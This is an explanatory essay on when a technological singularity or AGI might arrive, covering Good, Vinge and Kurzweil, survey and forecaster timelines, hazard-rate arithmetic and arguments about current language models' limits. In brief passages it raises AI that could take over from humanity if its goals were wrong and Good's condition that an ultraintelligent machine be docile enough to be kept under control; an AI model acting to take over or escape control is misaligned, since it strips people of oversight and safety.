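# Whether the technological singularity is several decades away, and what that means for choices made now

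## What a singularity is and what a timeline states

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which smarter-than-human intelligence drives change too fast and too deep for people living before it to foresee. Most writers expect that intelligence to be artificial intelligence (AI). Estimates of when the period might begin range from the next few years to the next century, and some people doubt it will happen at all. The date matters to anyone now choosing a career, planning a research programme or drafting a law, because such choices can take decades to produce benefits. Much of the disagreement is about facts concerning computers and economies, but some arises only because people use "singularity" for different events, or name a single year when they mean a wide range.

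Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to history. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a 1950s conversation about ever faster technical progress, which appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann named no cause other than technical progress.

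### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same in turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a loop in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster or larger. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000.

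Good's argument leaves two gaps. First, it starts with a machine already far above human ability, and Good only guessed at how engineers would get there. He supposed that if they could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. Second, a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't determine how much better the new machine will be or how long each round of improvement will take. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't establish that, and economists and AI researchers still dispute it.

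Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, focused more on what people can know. His *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) describes a point at which people must discard their old models because a new reality has taken over. He argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would surpass humans roughly as much as humans surpass other animals. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers, who try to say concretely what technology will do, already felt an opaque wall across the future.

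AI is only one of the four routes to the singularity that Vinge describes. Large computer networks might "wake up", links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge considered a superhuman mind essential to the singularity. Without one, he thought, the acceleration von Neumann described would end in a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

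We can forecast some features of an event without being able to predict others, so we can estimate when a singularity will come without foreseeing what follows. Vinge's limit applies to what lies beyond the threshold, and he said he would be surprised if the threshold itself came before 2005 or after 2030. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood makes the converse point with a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, even though the devastation is predictable.

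In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He based his forecast on trends. By his estimate, the rate at which basic technical approaches replace one another doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Growth on his curve is continuous and finite, and it looks vertical only to people whose own thinking has not sped up. Kurzweil expects many people to keep pace by merging with their machines. He also thinks we can partly see past Vinge's wall, because humans can reason abstractly well enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity, just as physicists can reason about black holes without visiting one.

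Some possible futures would fit one of these three accounts but not another, although the accounts overlap so much that readers often take them for one theory. If AI systems designed better AI systems for a few rounds and then stalled a little above the human level, Vinge's superhuman minds would exist, but Good's explosion would have ended early. If technology advanced rapidly for fifty years without any mind smarter than a person, that might literally meet Kurzweil's definition, which concerns the pace and depth of change, but it would not meet Vinge's. If superhuman minds instead arrived over forty years, with the public following each step, Kurzweil's account would need little revision, but there would have been no wall. Wood, who allows at most a decade for the change, would not call that a singularity either.

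The singularity can be defined as a period in which smarter-than-human intelligence drives change too fast and deep to foresee. This definition combines Good and Vinge's idea that such intelligence would cause the change, Vinge's idea that we can't foresee what follows, and Kurzweil's idea of a period of rapid change.

### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Forecasters usually estimate when AI will reach a level that might lead to the singularity, rather than dating the singularity itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence, a newer name for something close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, such as a mind of human quality that runs a million times faster, from strong superhumanity,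 which would involve a different quality of thought. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run at high speed through a thousand years of experience might never reach a single human insight.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It is AI that changes civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. An AGI might transform very little if it cost more to run than the people it could replace. A system with too many gaps in its abilities to be called AGI could still double the pace of research if those gaps didn't hinder research.

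All of these borders are vague, but the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the terms are still useful, contrary to some commentators. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning under uncertainty, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers see the cloud from below and talk about what it will be like to stand inside it, and then above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze, and visibility gradually falls to a few metres before improving again. They can't say at any step that they have just entered the cloud, yet at some point they are plainly in it and later plainly above it. The concept of a cloud is still useful to them, because it lets them prepare by roping themselves together for the poor visibility and packing cameras for the view.

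In Ord's analogy, concepts of this kind help most at the planning stage, when the hikers are still on the ground, and least when it is debatable whether they apply. Ord thinks AI has begun to enter that debatable stage. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current frontier systems already count as AGI, and although Ord sets the bar higher, he accepts that this is open to debate.

Vagueness makes forecasts hard to compare. Ord collects several thresholds from other people's forecasts, including AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last threshold covers plumbing and nursing and includes a condition on price, while the remote-jobs threshold does neither. Two forecasters could agree about every technical fact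 and still name years far apart because they answered different questions.

### Ability, use and acceleration

The arrival of advanced AI could refer to at least three dates: when machines become able to do the work, when the economy uses them for it, and when economic growth or scientific progress speeds up as a result. Ord's examples of civilisational change happen to include one of each: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The dates could be close together or decades apart, depending on how quickly capable AI changes the world outside the laboratory.

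Kurzweil most clearly separates the date of human-level AI from the date of the singularity. He expects the first in 2029 and the second in 2045. By 2029, he expects a machine to pass a valid Turing test, meaning that judges in conversation cannot tell it from a person. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) calls machines that match the range and subtlety of human intelligence "just the precursor" to the singularity. In his view, the singularity comes when machines have redesigned themselves so often and so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress.

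The sixteen years come from a calculation in Kurzweil's book, which *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts, 2015) reconstructs. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. For the early 2030s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Since a trillion is a billion times a thousand, each year's new machines would together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, matching all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new machines would exceed the human total a billion times over. He considers that expansion of intelligence profound enough to call a singularity, but not the one in the early 2030s.

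AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, objected that nothing singles out a factor of a billion. If the machines built each year match the whole of humanity, it is hard to see why the world would go another decade without disruption. The date also depends heavily on one growth rate. Kurzweil says that the power of information technology doubles about every year, which multiplies it by a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty. At that rate, a billionfold increase starting in the early 2030s would take until the early 2060s. Reaching it by the mid-2040s requires an average doubling time of roughly half a year, and Kurzweil does assume that growth speeds up. Without that acceleration, his singularity would come well after 2045.

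Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date for two decades, but the predicted gain in intelligence has changed. Galeon and Reedy (2017) reported in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* that he spoke that year of people multiplying their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. The publisher of his 2024 sequel advertised a millionfold enhancement by 2045, with superintelligence arriving during the 2030s. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report on the sequel, notes that the book keeps both the 2029 and 2045 dates.

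Wood distrusts the extrapolation for several reasons. Transistors no longer shrink as fast as they did. Software breakthroughs follow no simple curve, and a single one can lead to far more progress than anyone expected, as deep learning did around 2012. Technical progress also needs a reasonably stable society. Some of these factors would delay the singularity and others would bring it sooner. Wood therefore prefers to estimate the probability that the singularity will have arrived by a given year, and he warns that even this is hard.

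### Timelines as distributions

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the year in which some defined level of AI, or of its effects, arrives. On a graph of the distribution, the area under the curve between two dates is the chance that the event happens between them. The mode is the most likely year, where the curve peaks. The median is the year that splits the probability in half. An 80% interval runs from the year by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival to the year by which the forecaster gives a 90% chance.

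Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His distribution has a mode of 2028, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval that runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. People who hear "2028" will probably take it for a prediction, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. "Four years", the distance to his median when Ord wrote, is not much better as a summary, because it leaves out a one-in-ten chance of arrival within a year and a one-in-ten chance that the wait exceeds twenty-five years.

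Kokotajlo's curve, like most of the others that Ord reproduces, rises quickly and then trails off in a long right tail, because arrival cannot come earlier than tomorrow but can come almost any number of years from now. The tail makes the average year of arrival later than the median, sometimes by decades. It also means that people can argue even when they agree on the curve. One person says that AI might transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. Ord points out that both statements are true of his own distribution.

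The curve need not add up to 100% either, because the event may never happen. Vinge took this possibility seriously, writing that if single neurons do far more computing than most estimates assume, the largest computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off once engineers failed to automate the design work. People would probably see a golden age, but progress would also end.

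A forecaster's median date for AGI depends on whether she includes the chance that it never comes. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that AGI never comes, and a median of 2045 if it does. Her chance of AGI by 2045 is then half of 80%, or 40%. Her overall median is later, in the year by which she gives AGI a 62.5% chance of having arrived if it ever does, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Published medians of both kinds appear side by side, often without a label.

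### The hazard rate

Planners often need to know the hazard rate, which is how likely the event is in a particular year if it has not happened already. Actuaries use the same idea for deaths. Among people who reach ninety, the share who die at that age is much higher than it is among all people.

Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If the hazard rate *h* is the same in each of those years, the chance of getting through all five without the event is (1 − *h*)⁵, and this must equal 80%:

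(1 − *h*)⁵ = 0.80, so *h* = 1 − 0.80^(1/5) ≈ 0.044

A 20% chance over five years is about 4.4% a year. Dividing 20% by five gives 4%, which is slightly too low because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't already happened.

A constant hazard rate of 4.4% a year would bring the chance of arrival to 50% in fifteen to sixteen years, around 2041, and to about 59% after twenty years. Ord's own median is 2038, so his hazard rate must rise after the first five years, to an average of about 6.5% a year between 2031 and 2038. But his 80% interval stretches to a hundred years, so his average rate after 2038 must drop below 2%. The rate may rise and then fall because, if the present wave of investment and research passes without transformative AI, that would be evidence that the obstacles were probably deeper than they looked.

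The same arithmetic shows how a forecast should change as time passes without the event. Ord divides Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. If the event has not happened by January 2029, the 28% drops out and the other 72 points become the whole. The chance of arrival after January 2037 then rises from 24% to 24 in 72, or one in three, even though Kokotajlo has not changed his view of how likely the remaining periods are relative to each other.

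"Several decades away" also needs a cutoff year. Two decades from 2026 is 2046, so an arrival in 2046 or later counts as late. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is one year too early to count. The cutoff also has to apply to a specific event, because someone who expects AGI in 2032, wide use of it in the 2040s and a great acceleration of science in 2055 expects early AGI and a late singularity.

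## How much chance forecasters give to a late arrival

In spring 2026 a large panel of AI experts gave roughly a two-in-three chance that AGI will arrive in 2046 or later, or never. Most individual writers on AI timelines put that chance between one in ten and one in two, and some heads of AI laboratories predict AGI before 2030. These groups mean different things by AGI, see different amounts of unpublished research and have different reasons to prefer an early or a late date.

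### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists) and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events. In its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If AGI comes by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

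LEAP defines AGI strictly. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers but lagged behind good air-traffic controllers would not qualify.

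The 2050 median applies only if AGI comes this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the overall median to the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The experts' conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that year is about halfway between them, around 2057. The same method gives a 31% chance of AGI before 2046, a 49% chance between 2046 and the end of the century, and a 20% chance that it comes later or never.

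Those figures are approximate, partly because the straight line between the published points is a guess. Multiplying medians is also unreliable, since the expert with the median chance of AGI may not be the one with the median date. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century. If it does, they give it a 50%, 30% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the three experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 50%, 24% and 45%, with a median of 45%.

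LEAP also asks about AGI indirectly, by having panelists forecast whether and when more than half of them will agree that it exists. They might agree too soon, but they might also take years to recognize a system that already meets the definition, or raise their standards as machines improve. The 2050 median could therefore be somewhat later than the date by which the panel expects AGI to exist.

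The institute once blurred this distinction. Its launch report presented an answer about what panelists would say as a plain probability, and the institute restored the original wording after critics objected, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge that AI in 2030 most closely resembles a "rapid" progress scenario. This is very different from a 23% chance of the scenario. An expert who felt sure that exactly 23% of panelists would choose it would see almost no chance of a majority choosing it.

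In another LEAP question, closer to the singularity itself, the panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10, which is arguably the closest level to a singularity. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, while superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%.

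On average, the experts give levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance by 2040, although the panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. Some of that difference is statistical, because a few very confident experts can raise an average more than a median. Some experts may also expect AI to change the world as much as farming did before it meets every clause of LEAP's definition.

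### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts polls a wider group, researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) reports that the researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds by 2098.

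Taken literally, those answers contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Yet the researchers' date for occupations is 56 years later than their date for tasks. They give a late arrival less than an even chance when asked about tasks and more than an even chance when asked about occupations.

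According to the survey report, the reason for so large a gap is unclear, and differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, offers the explanation that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. Many respondents may have understood the question that way, but it asks when occupations could be automated, which can be long before any employer automates them. Perhaps "occupation" makes respondents think of a whole person, such as a nurse or a judge, while "task" makes them think of something small enough to imagine a computer doing.

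The statistical analysis adds further uncertainty. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some researchers for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski explains that the analyst must then fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Those choices probably affect a date like 2098, far out in the tail of the distribution, much more than one like 2042.

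The survey's sample is broad but has gaps. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It kept 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the survey drew its names from venues where those companies now publish less. The answers were published 21 months after they were collected, so they predate nearly all the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

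The survey's forecast date for all tasks has moved closer in each round, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Anyone who confidently expects the next round to give an earlier date has a reason to move their own forecast earlier now, because a forecast should already account for expected news.

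But expert estimates haven't always started in the 2060s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016; short version 2014) reports a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Its median date is close to those of LEAP and AI Impacts today, although the samples and definitions differ. So at least some of the change in AI Impacts' dates may reflect who answered the surveys.

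Respondents to a newer poll gave much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Only 12.7% put superintelligence more than 25 years away. The sample is small, and Cybernews required AGI only to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a far easier standard to meet than LEAP's.

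### Individual forecasters and prediction markets

"Long timelines" now usually means something shorter than a late arrival. Forethought summarises an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner on how the phrase's meaning has changed. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away, while people with long timelines did not expect it within 30 years, and perhaps not this century. Now many prominent sceptics of short timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who is at the long end of the current debate, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. That is one year before the range counted as late, but it implies a nearly 50% chance of 2046 or later.

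Ord's median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so he puts 40% of his probability in the nine decades after 2038. If the hazard rate were constant over those decades, the chance of an arrival in 2046 or later would be about 43%. His curve slopes downwards, so his figure is probably nearer 40%. Kokotajlo gives 24% to everything after January 2037 and 10% or more to dates beyond 2050, so his chance of a late arrival is somewhere between those two figures.

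In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers arrival after 2045 or never. He attributes that remainder mostly to "a residual uncertainty" that he may be fundamentally wrong about everything, and partly to respect for intelligent people who expect much slower change.

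The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, forecasts a narrower milestone called the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives three individual estimates. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, but the date by which he gave a 90% chance of arrival was October 2070. Brendan Halstead's corresponding dates were January 2029 and January 2050, and Kokotajlo's were November 2027 and April 2030. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible, so any regulation or deliberate pause that slowed them would push these dates back.

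The table converts these forecasts into the chance that arrival comes in 2046 or later, or never. The figures in the last column are approximate.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | 2046 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | about 2057 | 69% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | under 50% |
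| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | over 50% |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | just under 50% |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 40% |
| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 10–24% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | 2030 | over 10% |

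Forecasts on prediction sites have moved the furthest. On Metaculus, which combines forecasts from members of the public, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Ord notes that the combined forecast is still spread over a very wide range of dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models that extrapolate from computing power, in the 2030s.

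In November 2026 the AI Futures forecasters sharply revised their forecast. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. On 5 November it reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define that milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

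The new medians depend heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. METR gave a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

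Kokotajlo's dates had already moved several times. A few years ago his median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, and he later pushed it back a little. His automated-coder median then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and to November 2027 by August. Careful forecasters should revise often when evidence arrives quickly, so a reader who adopts their latest median should expect it to move again, perhaps by years.

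### Laboratory leaders, incentives and selection

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has repeatedly shortened his forecast. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and suggested around 2030, or possibly sooner, by May 2026. Later that year he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it could come within two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) says that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he called 2030 the latest plausible date for similar AI.

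Such leaders see models and experiments that the public does not, so their forecasts could be informative. They also have reasons to name early dates, which help them raise money, hire staff and get governments to listen. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, though that doesn't show that his date is insincere.

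Much of the disagreement could arise because people's views affect where they choose to work, even if everyone is honest. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff may have seen better evidence. But people who expect AI to transform the world soon also have more reason than doubters to choose a laboratory over a university. Interviews with 25 people can't separate these two explanations.

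The same problem affects the non-profits that warn about AI. People join them because they already take the danger seriously, and Mother Jones describes their circle as a small world. When several members shorten their timelines within a week of reading the same report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among several independent forecasters. Superforecasters have less stake in the answer, but they earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, so nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2047.

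### How earlier forecasts turned out

Good, one of the idea's founders, predicted a date of 2000, which was too early. Vinge, another founder, predicted a range that ends in 2030, which may soon prove too early as well. People who expect a late arrival often cite failed predictions like these.

Failed predictions of AGI are weaker evidence than they seem that forecasters usually expect it too soon, because until AGI arrives, only predictions that named too early a date can fail. Someone who predicted in 1965 that ultraintelligent machines would come in 2150 has not yet been proved wrong, even if his estimate was far off. A list of failed predictions will therefore contain only early ones, whether AGI is two years away or two hundred. To learn which way forecasters usually err, we need predictions about smaller events that have already happened or had time to happen.

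Recent forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, scored his own and others' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He begins with FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he had forecast that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

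The results were similar for programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the jump in score suggests. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

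Revenue has also grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high.

The forecasts were furthest off on research mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

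Other evaluations found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a separate survey and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

At least one prominent forecast was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%, and by August it was 70–90%. That is a small error for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. Todd has a similar rule of thumb for company leaders' predictions. If they say something will happen in six months, he expects it in six to eighteen.

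### From benchmark scores to arrival dates

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 looked more than five years ahead, but it nearly came true after 13 months. If LEAP's experts overestimated the wait for AGI by the same factor of about five, the wait would shrink from 24 years to about 5, and their conditional median would move from 2050 to 2031. There are good reasons to doubt a correction that large.

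Part of the error was about how test scores behave, more than about AI. Todd says he failed to appreciate how scores move when underlying progress is steady. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds the same few points each year will be far too low once a score starts to climb. Someone could make that mistake about FrontierMath and still correctly judge how far AI was from doing a lawyer's job.

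Benchmark designers also need tasks that a computer can mark, and these are the easiest tasks for AI companies to train on. LEAP's definition of AGI depends on the occupations that are hardest for machines, where progress may have little to do with progress in competition mathematics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the companies' AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while projections from benchmarks give lengths more than thirty times greater.

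Forecasts about the wider economy have also held up better. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there have been none. Since a singularity is a change in the world, these correct forecasts deserve some weight alongside the incorrect ones about test scores.

Mathematics is the best evidence that the errors do carry over. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. If the September result holds, AI crossed that gap in about a year, and the surveyed researchers misjudged a real scientific achievement by 28 years. Other sciences may not follow as quickly, because mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. But an error that large would give the researchers little reason to trust their instinct that AGI is 24 years away.

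LEAP's panelists had seen some of these misses before they answered in spring 2026, and most changed their forecasts little. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a level. They may have reasoned that benchmarks are a poor guide to impact, or they may have been slow to revise.

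Suppose we should halve every waiting time LEAP's experts gave, a large correction but well short of a factor of five. Their conditional median would move from 2050 to 2038, and the year by which they give a 75% chance would move from 2065 to about 2045. Since they give an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, the chance that it arrives before 2046 would be about 60%. The other 40% would be the chance that it arrives later or never, and half of that is the experts' chance that it won't arrive before 2100.

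## The argument that present methods lack needed abilities

Many people still expect AGI to come late, even though progress has outrun the forecasts, because they think today's AI is missing something that more of the same can't provide. Their argument has three premises:

1. Transformative AI needs certain abilities that present systems lack.
2. Scaling up present methods, with larger models, more data and more computing power, won't supply those abilities.
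3. The ideas that would supply them will take decades to find.

The first two premises show only that somebody has to invent something. If the invention took three years, AI could still transform the world around 2030. The argument therefore supports a late date only if the search will take decades, and people who make the argument rarely defend that claim. Demis Hassabis accepts that present methods lack needed abilities but still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide reports that in April he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems that researchers still had to solve.

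### Five abilities that a whole job needs

The argument is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, giving it problems whose answers a computer can check and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. Critics say such a system can do many of the tasks in a job without being able to do the job.

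One argument is that LLMs can't learn on the job as employees do. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, describes asking LLMs to tidy transcripts and pick clips to post online. He rated them five out of ten, and they didn't improve with practice. His human editors became extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked. An LLM can pick up some of his taste within a session but loses it when the session ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next.

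People also learn from few examples. This matters because there is little training data for much of what a worker has to learn, such as one firm's accounts or one client's habits. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

A third ability is reliability on long tasks. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single error ruins the project, the AI will succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them, so reliability depends on catching errors as well as avoiding them.

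Research needs original judgement, which includes choosing a question worth answering, deciding what evidence would settle it and dropping an approach that has failed. An intelligence explosion depends heavily on this ability, because AI systems would have to improve AI without people to steer them.

Many jobs also need physical skill. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to make computers play draughts at an adult level than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how hard they are, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult. A lack of data may also contribute, since people have written down much of their reasoning but hardly any of what their hands do.

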